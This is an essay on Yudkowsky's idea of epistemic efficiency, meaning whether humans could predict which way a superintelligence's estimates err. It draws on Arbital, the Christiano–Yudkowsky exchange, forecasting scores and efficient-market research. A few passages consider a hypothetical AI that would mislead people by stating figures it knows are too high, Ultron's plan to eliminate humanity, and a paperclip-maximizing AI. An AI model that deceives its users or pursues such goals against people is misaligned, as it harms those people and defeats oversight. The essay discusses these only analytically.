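# Epistemic efficiency: whether humans could predict the errors of a superintelligence

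## What it means to say that a superintelligence's errors cannot be predicted

A reasoner is epistemically efficient relative to another if the other cannot predict in which direction the first one's estimates will be wrong. The American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea, and he expects a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human at practically all intellectual tasks, to be epistemically efficient relative to the whole of humanity. He models the idea on the stock market, where an investor can be quite sure that the price of a heavily traded share will move but have no idea which way.

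The usual example is a superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate will be wrong, because nobody can measure a star finely enough to count its atoms. But *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a now defunct site for explanations of mathematics and AI, argues that we should not think we know the estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led us to that conclusion would also be available to the superintelligence, which could make the same correction. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version with visiting aliens whose science is millennia ahead of ours. They would still miss the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but it would be odd to expect their estimate to be 10% too low because hydrogen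 atoms are very light and the aliens had probably overlooked that.

Yudkowsky claims that we will not be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors, however small they are. The claim is only about direction, not size. A bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram heavy has a directional error, meaning one that is predictably too high or too low, and anyone who notices it can get a better reading by subtracting a kilogram. A second scale, whose readings scatter by up to three kilograms and are too heavy as often as too light, is less accurate, but no fixed correction would improve its readings. Yudkowsky's claim is that a superintelligence's errors will look to us like those of the second scale.

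### The definition as a formula

In Arbital's wording, an efficient agent never makes a real error that you can "systematically predict in advance", and the epistemic half of this is that you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. The article stops at words, but the idea goes easily into the notation of probability. Call the estimator A and the observer B. Then A is epistemically efficient relative to B if

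E[T − x | x, K] = 0

Here T is the true value of the quantity and x is A's estimate of it, so the error, T − x, is positive if A guessed too low and negative if A guessed too high. K is everything B knows. The vertical bar means "given", and E is the expected value, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probabilities. So once B has heard A's estimate and considered everything else it knows, B should expect the error to average zero.

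Suppose A estimates the amount of hydrogen in a star at 100 units. Given that estimate and everything B knows about astronomy, there is a 20% chance that the true amount is 130, a 50% chance that it is 100 and a 30% chance that it is 80. The expected error is 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−20) = 0, so B has no reason to change the estimate, even though there is a 50% chance that A is off by 20 or more. Now suppose B also knows something that A has failed to take into account, which shifts the chances to 40%, 50% and 10%. The expected error becomes 12 − 2 = 10, so B should raise the estimate to 110. That correction lowers the expected squared error from 400 to 300, so A is not efficient relative to this better-informed B.

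In the balanced case, A is more likely to be too high (30%) than too low (20%), so B could make money on an even bet about the sign of the error. The formula allows this because the less likely error is larger. In If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the stock market. The market rises on most days, but this need not give investors an edge if an unlikely but larger fall balances the likely small gain. "Predicting the direction of an error" therefore has to mean predicting the direction of the average error.

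The x to the right of the bar also matters, because conditioning on the estimate rules out forecasters whose errors average out to zero but are still predictable. A forecaster who overreacts, for example, makes high estimates that are too high and low estimates that are too low. These errors can average out to zero over the long run, yet anyone who knows the habit can improve every estimate by pulling it towards the middle.

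K makes the formula demanding, arguably more demanding than the verbal definition. It includes B's private information, so one fact about the star that B knows and A does not could be enough to break the equality. And an expectation given K is what a flawless reasoner would conclude from B's knowledge, whereas a real person may know all the relevant facts and never draw the conclusion. Arbital's definition is about errors that you can actually predict, so an error doesn't count against A if B had the evidence but could not work out what it implied.

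It is also somewhat unclear whose probabilities go into the average. If they are long-run frequencies, the claim is empirical, and we could test it by collecting many estimates and seeing whether people can guess which way the errors lie. If they are B's own degrees of belief, the claim is a rule about what B ought to think. This reading is closer to the hydrogen example, which refers to what we should find ourselves believing. Someone who is mistakenly certain that a machine is too optimistic breaks the rule but doesn't refute the empirical claim.

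### Relative to whom, and in which domain

A is efficient only relative to some other agent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, and Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, that player should look at the board again for what they missed. Carlsen is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish. He may well make losing moves against Stockfish, but an ordinary player without a computer should not expect to find better ones.

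This respect is also limited to the game. *If Anyone Builds It* says that nobody on Earth has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general. Similarly, we might find nothing to correct in an estimator's figures for the mass of stars but a lot to correct in its figures for house prices. Arbital calls an agent "efficient", without qualifiers, only if it is efficient relative to all of humanity and across all domains. Such an agent would almost surely be a superintelligence.

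A chess move is a choice rather than an estimate, so strictly speaking Carlsen illustrates a related notion, instrumental efficiency. A is instrumentally efficient relative to B in a domain if B cannot find a better way to achieve A's goals than the one A chooses. B need not share those goals. Arbital's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. One person predicts that it will follow plan X, and another thinks of a plan Y that should yield more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to these people, then either it will not follow X, or Y has a flaw they missed, or X is better than it looked. They cannot conclude that the AI will choose Y, since it may have found a plan better than both.

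Stock prices are estimates and do not select among strategies, so the stock market is not a precedent for instrumental efficiency. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to get the best humanly imaginable design for a nuclear plant by spending a hundred million dollars on trading. Chess programs come closer, but Arbital counts them as instrumentally efficient only relative to ordinary people, not to a grandmaster with hours to think.

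### Neither omniscient nor merely more accurate

An efficient reasoner can still be badly wrong. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that physics limits how well any intelligence can predict. They rely mainly on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Weather simulations do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments give only limited help, because each extension of the forecast by the same amount of time requires cutting the initial uncertainty by another constant factor, and quantum effects limit how far it can be cut.

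A superintelligence can be epistemically efficient and still often be wrong. If it were asked for a town's temperature a month from now, it might do little better than the seasonal average. Its estimate would often be off by several degrees, but no human could predict whether it was too high or too low. Efficiency is easy to achieve in such domains because the observer cannot predict the outcome any better than the estimator can. A child who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is efficient relative to anyone who has no other information about the toss.

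When there is a lot to know, however, being better than B is far from enough to make A efficient relative to B. An opponent who is moderately stronger than you at chess will usually win, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. For Yudkowsky and Soares, efficiency begins when the gap is so large that a bad-looking move makes you doubt your own analysis. For estimates, if the formula holds, B cannot construct one with a smaller expected squared error than A's, even with A's help. But A can be far more accurate than B and still make errors that B can correct, as the steady bathroom scale does.

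### Calibration and the Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's estimate is a probability, and the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they assign a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In terms of the formula, calibration is efficiency relative to an observer who knows only the forecaster's estimate, so it is a weaker condition than efficiency relative to an observer who knows more.

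A forecaster who says "70%" every morning in a town where it rains on 70% of days is perfectly calibrated. But if two mornings in three are cloudy, and rain follows 95% of the cloudy mornings and 20% of the clear ones, anyone who looks at the sky can tell that the forecast is too low on cloudy days and too high on clear ones. The forecaster is therefore not efficient relative to people who can see the sky.

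Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the forecaster in the rainy town scores 0.21. A neighbour who looks out of the window and says 95% or 20% depending on what they see scores 0.085.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one who says 100% can expect a worse score of 0.20. If Anyone Builds It describes how an AI rewarded in proportion to the probability it assigned to what happened will instead learn to put 100% on the answer it considers most likely. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a score based on the logarithm of that probability,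 which developers use to train AI models. Honest forecasts also get the best expected score under this rule.

Neither score measures efficiency directly. A lower Brier score shows that one forecaster is more accurate than another. To show that the more accurate forecaster is also efficient, someone has to try to improve on its forecasts and fail.

### Where the idea comes from

*Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a collection on LessWrong, which took over the Arbital material, dates the articles to about 2015 to 2017 and lists epistemic and instrumental efficiency among their lesser known ideas. Yudkowsky's online book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives the hydrogen example in nearly its later form, with the Sun as the star and an underestimate of 10%. He used it to explain what economists mean by an efficient price, which is one whose average movement you cannot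 predict, and suggested that "relative efficiency" might be a better name. A price can be efficient relative to him and his readers without being efficient relative to a superintelligence.

The 2025 supplement also uses that name, but criticizes the word "efficient". The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit by using that information to predict price changes. People hear the hypothesis's name and start arguing about whether markets are wise and just. Yudkowsky and Soares wish economists had called it the "inexploitable prices hypothesis", because it means that certain markets are hard to exploit.

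That name suits shares better than estimates. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky himself had distinguished predictable errors from exploitable ones. An overpriced house may be certain to lose value, but nobody can bet against a single house, so the error is predictable without being exploitable. For an AI's estimates, it matters whether people can foresee the error, not whether they could profit from it.

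People disagree about how much depends on epistemic efficiency. Arbital used the idea to argue that corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can often see a company's mistake for years before the company corrects it. A commenter on the article objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. The commenter took it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", and saw no reason why the safety problem or the economic value of AI should change in kind at that threshold. Someone replying to the comment conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defended it as very plausible for a system with enough cognitive power, and as a compact answer to anyone who expects such a system to miss something that a human can see. The objection looks sound about danger, to the extent that an AI could do a great deal of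 harm while people could still correct some of its estimates. But the commenter made one exception, which was that the threshold does matter for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. That exception bears directly on whether people should ever overrule an AI's estimate.

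## The argument that a superior mind would already have corrected any error we can foresee

The hydrogen example rests on a single sentence in Arbital, to the effect that the superintelligence could reason as we do and make the same correction. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Suppose a person can foresee that a superintelligence will overestimate something. Some line of reasoning must have led the person to that conclusion.
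2. The same line of reasoning is open to the superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence follows it.
4. It lowers its estimate accordingly.
5. The estimate it finally gives is therefore not too high for the reason the person had in mind. If the person finds fault with the new estimate, the argument starts again from the top, so no foreseeable error survives.

Arbital claims only that the superintelligence *can* do these things, but the conclusion requires that it *does* them. A student may hand in a wrong exam answer even though they could easily have found the mistake.

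### The proof by contradiction

A comment under the Arbital article turns the argument into a short proof, which makes two assumptions. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. And superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the residual errors in their own predictions, meaning the errors that remain after all their corrections. Now suppose that humans could predict such an error. The superintelligence could predict it too, so it would know that it was biased, which contradicts the assumption that it is never knowingly biased. (The comment actually concludes that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", evidently a slip for "inefficient".)

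The proof works if "better than humans" means at least as good on every question, but that assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. A person who can foresee an error in an estimate can correct for it and produce a better one. The AI has already made every correction it knows of, so its own prediction of its remaining error is zero. Assuming that no human can beat that prediction means assuming that no human can improve on the estimate, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

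Defining a superintelligence as a system whose errors humans cannot predict doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves open whether the very capable AI systems that people might build would be superintelligences in that sense.

If "better" only means better on average, the assumption is much easier to believe, but the proof fails. A decathlon champion has the highest total score but usually loses some of the ten events. An AI might beat doctors on 98 out of 100 kinds of case, while doctors could still spot its mistakes on the other two. Even a system far better than any human at practically all intellectual tasks could have a few gaps like this.

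A better defence of the argument requires only that the AI know what humans think and give it the right weight, so the AI need not outdo humans at everything. If it has learned from experience that doctors do better on those two kinds of case, it can adopt the doctors' opinion there, and the doctors will no longer find anything to correct. This version is most convincing for published reasoning, which a capable AI can read. It is weaker for an idea that nobody has written down, and it does not cover private information, which can let even a much less accurate observer foresee an error.

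### Whether our reasoning is open to the superintelligence

To follow our reasoning, the superintelligence has to be able to entertain the ideas we reason with. Arbital acknowledges an implicit requirement that the AI always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any that a human or human institution uses. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that we could consider but the AI could not, we would make better predictions than it does.

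A program might be able to consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. If the program starts out undecided and sees 90 heads in 100 tosses, it will favour the 60% hypothesis by more than a million to one, and it will keep giving heads a 60% chance as the tosses continue. Its calculations are correct, but anyone who can imagine a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can tell that its forecasts are too low.

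No real AI can consider everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that such agents' models must fit within that world, so none of them can have a complete and exact model of it. But humans are under the same constraint, so it gives us no advantage by itself. To correct the errors we can foresee, a superintelligence needs only the hypotheses that humans use, and each of those fits in a human head or at most in an institution's records. An AI that learns from what people write seems able to acquire these hypotheses, though it could still dismiss one that deserved more attention.

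Time also limits which errors an AI corrects. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that good prediction takes planning, including choosing which thoughts to think and in what order. An AI that spends one second on a star may skip a consideration that occurred to an astronomer after ten years of studying the star. The AI would have found the consideration if it had looked, but the person who receives the estimate still gets one that omits it.

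Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to expect such gaps to close. There is only one reality to predict, so forecasters who start from the same information tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve. If a system makes a prediction mistake, they write, more computing power and data "may fix that prediction mistake automatically". This makes it plausible that foreseeable errors become rarer as AI systems improve. It doesn't establish how capable a system must be before none are left, so they seem right to say only "may".

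### Biases that a mind knows of and keeps

The assumption that an AI keeps no bias it knows of sounds like a basic requirement of rationality, and philosophers have defended something close to it for people. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between learning that one of your faculties is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth very well, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. They prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are about a subject. In one example, a geologist, Professor X, looks at Professor Z's track record and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. That conclusion may be reasonable until X discovers that she is Z. She should then change her views about geology, because the bad record is evidence that they are wrong.

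The philosopher Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, examines a rule that would make this kind of self-correction a general requirement:

p(A | p(A) = n) = n

Here p is a person's degree of confidence, so under the rule, you should be 70% confident of rain, supposing that your confidence in rain is 70%. The rule is much like the formula for epistemic efficiency, except that the estimator and the observer are the same person. Someone who breaks the rule thinks their own present confidence is too high or too low, which raises the question of why they don't change it.

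Christensen nevertheless rejects the rule. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that he, like many other people, probably has a confidence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Far more people have this faint suspicion than are the Messiah, so even if he has it, the chance that it is true must be below one in a million. He should therefore think that this confidence, if he has it, is more than a hundred times too high. He can reasonably think so because he isn't certain what his own degrees of confidence are. Christensen argues that even an ideally rational agent should not be completely certain that it reads its own mind correctly. This exception is fairly narrow for an AI that writes its estimate down, because the AI can look at the number. It is wider for assumptions that influence the number but don't appear in the AI's stated reasoning.

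A mind can also foresee some errors and still not correct them. Christensen describes an incorrigible anti-expert, a person who will believe a certain claim if and only if it is false. Other people can believe the opposite of whatever the anti-expert believes. The anti-expert cannot, because believing the claim would be a reason to think it false, and not believing it would be a reason to think it true.

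A superintelligence could end up in a similar position without any fault in its reasoning. Suppose it has to announce the probability that a certain man will raise his hand, and he has resolved to raise it if the announced figure is below 50% and keep it down otherwise. If the AI says 30%, he raises his hand and the figure was too low, while if it says 70%, he keeps his hand down and the figure was too high. Anyone who knows his plan can tell which way the announced figure is wrong, and so can the AI, but no figure it could announce would be right. Although the case is contrived, it shows that no mind can be efficient on every question if people can make the answer depend on what it says.

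People often know about a bias and fail to get rid of it. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) argues against Egan and Elga that real people can become more rational by believing they are anti-experts. But a person who keeps a bias can still give unbiased answers. Someone who knows an optical illusion can report that two lines are equal even though they still look unequal. The argument about superintelligence requires only that the final answer be free of foreseeable error, so an AI with stubborn internal biases could meet that requirement by adjusting its answers.

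A superior mind would also have to want to correct the error. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable minds to converge on the same predictions, but they think equally capable minds can have very different goals. An AI with a reason to mislead people could have accurate beliefs and still state figures that it knows are too high.

### Ultron and the time machine

The argument looks stronger in Yudkowsky's main use of it, which is to reject stories in which a very capable AI overlooks something any reader can see. If Anyone Builds It takes an example from the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Ultron, a supposedly brilliant AI directed to promote world peace, concludes that the surest way to end war is to get rid of humans. It attaches rockets to a city to lift it and drop it like a meteor, and guards the city with flying humanoid robots that the heroes can defeat by punching them. If much of the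 audience can think of better plans, Yudkowsky and Soares ask, wouldn't a dangerously smart AI do so too? In December 2024 they put the question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and it promptly listed more effective methods. They add that if GPT-4o got these from the internet, a sufficiently intelligent Ultron would have looked there too.

The Ultron example is about instrumental efficiency, since Ultron's mistake is a bad plan rather than a bad estimate. But the same reply applies to stories about machines with mistaken beliefs. A commenter on Arbital mentions films in which the machine cannot understand love or the human drive for self-sacrifice. An epistemically efficient AI would not have this blind spot, because a human who knew about it could predict the AI's errors about people.

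Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* offers a way to avoid such stories. It replaces the brooding mind that wants paperclips with a time machine connected to an output channel. For every possible output, the machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain, and it always gives the output that leads to the most. It has no mind and no intentions. People who imagine a mind are tempted to imagine persuading it, for instance by explaining that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. People who picture a time machine wouldn't try to argue with it, and are more likely to ask how many paperclips the universe could be turned into and how to make them.

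According to Arbital, the metaphor exaggerates. The time machine could produce a 4096-bit encryption key at once, simply because that output works, and no real superintelligence could do this. But as far as we can tell, both choose actions only for their results. A chess program from 1985 might have a visible habit of moving its queen more often than winning requires. An ordinary player watching a program from 2015 can find no such habit and can explain its moves only by saying that they were likely to win.

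The metaphor helps correct wishful thinking about persuasion, but it gives no evidence that an AI will be efficient. The machine can see the future, so it never overlooks a good plan. The dispute is over whether an AI that has to search for its plans would ever overlook one that a human can see.

An AI could also avoid every mistake that a film audience would notice and still make serious ones. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post from January 2025, argues that people learn mostly by trying and failing, so a superintelligence that attempts something radically new will also fail at times, perhaps catastrophically. The post expresses doubt that humans will be able to recognize those errors. One commenter expected mistakes to disappear almost completely above a certain level of extreme superintelligence. Both views are compatible with epistemic efficiency, which does not depend on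 how many mistakes the AI still makes.

### Why corporations are said to lack the property

People sometimes say that corporations are already superintelligences. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles argues that it is reasonable to treat a corporation as an agent, since it makes decisions and acts in the world to achieve goals. Yudkowsky uses efficiency to show where the comparison fails.

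Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that corporations are far better than any individual at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But adding people helps little on tasks that do not divide up well. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would probably not have played far above the level of its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a crowd of opponents who chose their moves together. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

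Corporations aren't epistemically efficient either, except perhaps a very few with well-funded internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Arbital suggests such markets are rare because their predictions often embarrass overconfident managers. A company's share price can be efficient even when the company is not. Shares often rise just after a company dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The investors could not make money by correcting the mistake itself, so it went on for years.

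Arbital also extends its nuclear plant example from markets to corporations. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, a sufficiently well-written contract with one would get us the best plant design, but nobody thinks it would.

This is a good argument against calling corporations superintelligences, but it also raises a problem for the claim that a capable system corrects every error it could know about. Companies often make mistakes that somebody inside them knows about and could explain. Arbital would presumably answer that a corporation consists of separate people with their own interests, whereas an AI could enlarge a single mind or work through perfectly cooperative copies of itself. If so, the claim depends largely on whether knowledge in one part of a large AI system reliably reaches the part that gives the answer.

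### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a comment on the Arbital article's passage about corporations, that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency. He granted that a corporation might not count as a superintelligence, but thought this had little bearing on how people use the analogy. He considered it roughly as reasonable to ask how to align an organization with human values as to ask how to align an AI, and he expected many solutions for AI to apply to organizations too. He would think so even if corporations were epistemically efficient.

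He also objected more generally that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. He thought that assuming an AI "smarter in every way" makes the safety problem easier. He traced many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to his own willingness to assume, as a first step, an AI that is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. A comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard because the AI is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

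Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and pointed to market prices and game-playing programs as understandable precedents. But he conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than necessary. The Ultron example supports this, since an AI only needs to match an attentive film audience, not the best efforts of all humanity, to reject Ultron's plan. Arbital likewise calls efficiency relative to human civilization sufficient but not necessary for an AI to anticipate any tactic that a human has thought of.

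Part of Yudkowsky's reply seems too strong. He wrote that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is not relevant, because it must not even be able to play superhuman chess. But his article counts superhuman chess programs as efficient only relative to ordinary people, so superhuman play evidently requires no greater efficiency than that.

In his comment, Christiano does not dispute that a sufficiently powerful AI would be efficient. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much safety researchers should care about this, and Christiano seems to have the stronger argument. Neither of them says how powerful the AI would have to be.

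### How large the gap has to be

The moderately stronger chess opponent in If Anyone Builds It, whose blunders you can sometimes spot, also shows why the five steps don't work for every superior mind. This opponent sees the same board as you, knows the same rules and wants to win. They could have worked out that the move was a blunder, and would then have avoided it, but this time they didn't work it out.

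The argument relies on a gap in ability so large that humans practically never foresee a real error. Navigation software does not seem to be that far ahead of us. One commenter on the Arbital article guessed that when Google Maps appears to be making you do something stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

The gap between an AI's accuracy and yours can become large enough that you should usually doubt your own analysis when the AI looks wrong. Suppose you check 1,000 of an AI's estimates. You notice 50 real errors and mistakenly think you see errors in 20 other estimates. When you believe the AI is wrong, you are right 50 times out of 70, or 71% of the time. Now suppose a better AI makes only one error in 1,000 that you would notice, and you still mistakenly see 20. You are then right one time in 21, or about 5% of the time.

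A more careful checker, with only one false alarm in 1,000 estimates, would still be right half the time when claiming to have found an error by the better AI. The AI therefore needs a larger lead over careful people than over careless ones. To be efficient relative to all of humanity, it would need a large enough lead over the most careful checker on every question.

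## Financial markets as the model: what makes prices hard to beat, and where they are beaten

Yudkowsky's main precedent for an estimate whose errors nobody can foresee is the price of a heavily traded share. Traders correct share prices because they make money by removing any mispricing they spot. The argument about superintelligence lacks a known mechanism of correction like this.

If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked Super Mario Bros. and expects the company to do well. But the people who sell him the shares at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too. Suppose instead that nobody in finance had heard of the game and a share cost $1. A hedge fund then discovers the game and works out that a share is worth $14. It buys from everyone willing to sell at $1, then has to offer $2, $5 and $10 to find more sellers. It keeps buying until the price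 is about $14, where one more share would earn it nothing. A second fund that discovers the game the next day and reasons just as well can't profit, because the price is already about $14.

The reverse happens when a share is too expensive. A trader can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. These sales push the price down. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes efficient prices as a natural result of competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

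Yudkowsky and Soares claim that you can't beat the market price of most shares most of the time, but they think it is sometimes possible. Some of their friends made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect shares.

### Fama's three forms of the hypothesis

Eugene Fama gave the efficient market hypothesis its standard formulation in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970). He called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and he sorted tests of this idea by the kind of information involved. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can profit by studying price charts. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all obviously public information, such as announcements of annual earnings. In the strong form, they reflect even information that only a few people, such as company insiders, have.

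In simplified notation, Fama's condition is

E[p − m | Φ] = 0

Here p is the next price, m is the price that investors should expect according to some theory of returns, and Φ is the information in question. If investors required no return, m would be today's price, and prices would form a martingale. The condition closely resembles the formula for epistemic efficiency, with Φ in place of the observer's knowledge K.

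The three forms of market efficiency carry over to an AI. People might be unable to predict its errors from its past errors, from anything published, or from any information, public or private. Arbital's argument doesn't cover private information, so it supports the semi-strong form at most.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. He still called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. Laboratory markets also suggest that prices are less efficient at reflecting private information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

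### The record of professional fund managers

Most professional fund managers fail to beat the market, which is evidence that prices are hard to beat. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, after 79% did worse in 2025. The figure was 89% over the five years to the end of 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA By the Numbers*, and 93% over 20 years, according to the financial writer Sam Ro. *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026) reports that most of these funds beat the index in only three of 25 years.

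These figures come from a company that sells indexes, and its method is a little harsh because it counts a fund that closes or merges during the period as a failure. Fees matter more, because a fund pays its analysts and traders out of its clients' money while an index has no costs, so a manager with a slight ability to predict prices would still fall behind. Morningstar (2026) found that picking from the cheapest fifth of funds improved an investor's chances in 16 of 20 categories. The record therefore shows that few managers predict prices well enough to cover their costs, which is weaker than showing that nobody can predict them.

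Results also differ a lot between markets. In Morningstar's comparison with index funds over ten years, only 5% of active funds that buy shares in large, fast-growing American companies succeeded, compared with more than 44% of those that buy corporate bonds or property shares around the world. This fits the idea that efficiency holds in some domains and not in others.

Some fund managers do beat the market, but it is less clear whether they can do so repeatedly. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, followed the large-company funds that ranked in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. They take this as evidence of luck rather than skill. But 49% of the funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there in both of the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

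Fashions in the market may explain both results better than luck or skill. Funds that hold similar shares do well together for a few years and then badly together. In the same data, 49% of the large-company funds that ranked in the worst quarter over the three years to 2022 ranked in the best quarter over the following three, a larger reversal than luck alone would produce.

### What happens to an anomaly once everyone knows about it

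An anomaly is a pattern in returns that an efficient market should not contain. In the best-known one, momentum, shares that have recently risen a lot go on to do better than shares that have recently fallen. Since this prediction uses only past prices, momentum seems to contradict even the weak form of market efficiency. It also persisted after Jegadeesh and Titman described it in 1993. In 2001 they reported that its returns had since gone up.

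Most anomalies do worse than that. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that published studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, McLean and Pontiff calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and short selling the fifth it ranked lowest. The average return was 0.58% a month in the data the original studies used. Compared with that figure, it was 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

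A search through enough variables will find some that predicted returns only by chance, and these fail on new data. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most the 26% to such chance findings, and at least the remaining 32 points to investors learning from the studies. Other evidence fits the idea that investors learned from them. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, as did short selling of those predicted to do badly. Returns after publication were also lower for anomalies that were cheap to exploit.

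The 32-point estimate could still be too high. The period before publication averaged less than five years and the period after it 13 years, so some of the drop could come from patterns fading with age. However, the result holds when McLean and Pontiff allow for a general trend over time.

Publishing a market anomaly is much like telling an AI about a bias in its estimates. After publication, the typical error in the market shrank by more than half but did not disappear. An AI might correct more of its error, because it can change an estimate without risking money, but people would have to check its new estimates to find out.

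Auditors, the people or programs that look for patterns in a predictor's errors, will find some patterns that are accidents. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report on AI in finance, calculates that an investor who tests 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% level of significance will find about 500 that seem to work. An auditor who tested an AI in the same way for 10,000 biases it did not have would wrongly detect about 500.

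### Predictable returns that are not mistakes

Even a real and lasting pattern in prices need not be an error. Suppose a share will be worth $120 next year if the economy does well and $80 if there is a recession, with equal chances. It sells for $95 but will be worth $100 on average, so anyone can predict an average gain of about 5%. But the share loses value in a recession, just when its owners may have lost their jobs and need the money, so they buy it only at a discount. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* explains that the theory of efficient markets allows for such expected price rises as compensation to investors who dislike risk.

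This leads to the joint hypothesis problem. To test whether prices are right, you need a theory of what the right price would be, including how much investors should be paid for risk. If small companies' shares earn more than the theory predicts, the market may be inefficient or the theory may be wrong, and you can't tell which from the returns alone. Fama acknowledged in 1970 that the results of such tests depend partly on the assumed model, and said this was unavoidable if the hypothesis was to be tested at all.

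McLean and Pontiff's before-and-after comparison helps somewhat to distinguish mispricing from payment for risk. They cite the economist John Cochrane, who argued that a payment for risk should survive publicity, since investors who learn of it will still not want the risk. Mispricing should fade as people trade against it, so much of what faded after publication was probably mispricing. What remained could be payment for risk, or mispricing that is too expensive to trade away.

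Testing whether people can predict an AI's errors is difficult because it requires knowing the right answers. If astronomers think an AI's figure for the hydrogen in a star is too high, the AI may be wrong, or their model of the star may be, and no one can look up the answer. The problem is much smaller for questions such as tomorrow's rainfall, where the answer soon becomes known. So the claim that people can't predict a superintelligence's errors will be hardest to test on the questions where people would most want its help.

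Payment for risk also has a parallel in forecasting: a forecaster may lean in one direction on purpose because errors in the other direction do more harm. Suppose a hospital asks an AI how many beds it will need, and the AI considers 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 equally likely. Each empty bed counts as a loss of one unit, and each missing bed as a loss of three. The expected loss is 24 units if the AI answers 100, which is the average, 18 if it answers 110, and 20 if it answers 120. The best answer is therefore 110, which is ten beds too high on average.

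Anyone who knows these costs can predict the direction of the error, so by the formula the AI is not epistemically efficient. But changing the answer to 100 would make the hospital worse off. The AI answered a different question and made no mistake about the number of patients. The hospital could get an unshaded figure by asking for the average or for the full list of probabilities.

An auditor has to know what the AI was trying to minimize before calling a predictable error a failure of reasoning. But one can invent losses that would make almost any bias look rational, just as a defender of efficient markets can invent a risk to explain almost any anomaly. Such an explanation deserves belief only if someone can show that the losses are real.

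### Why some errors remain

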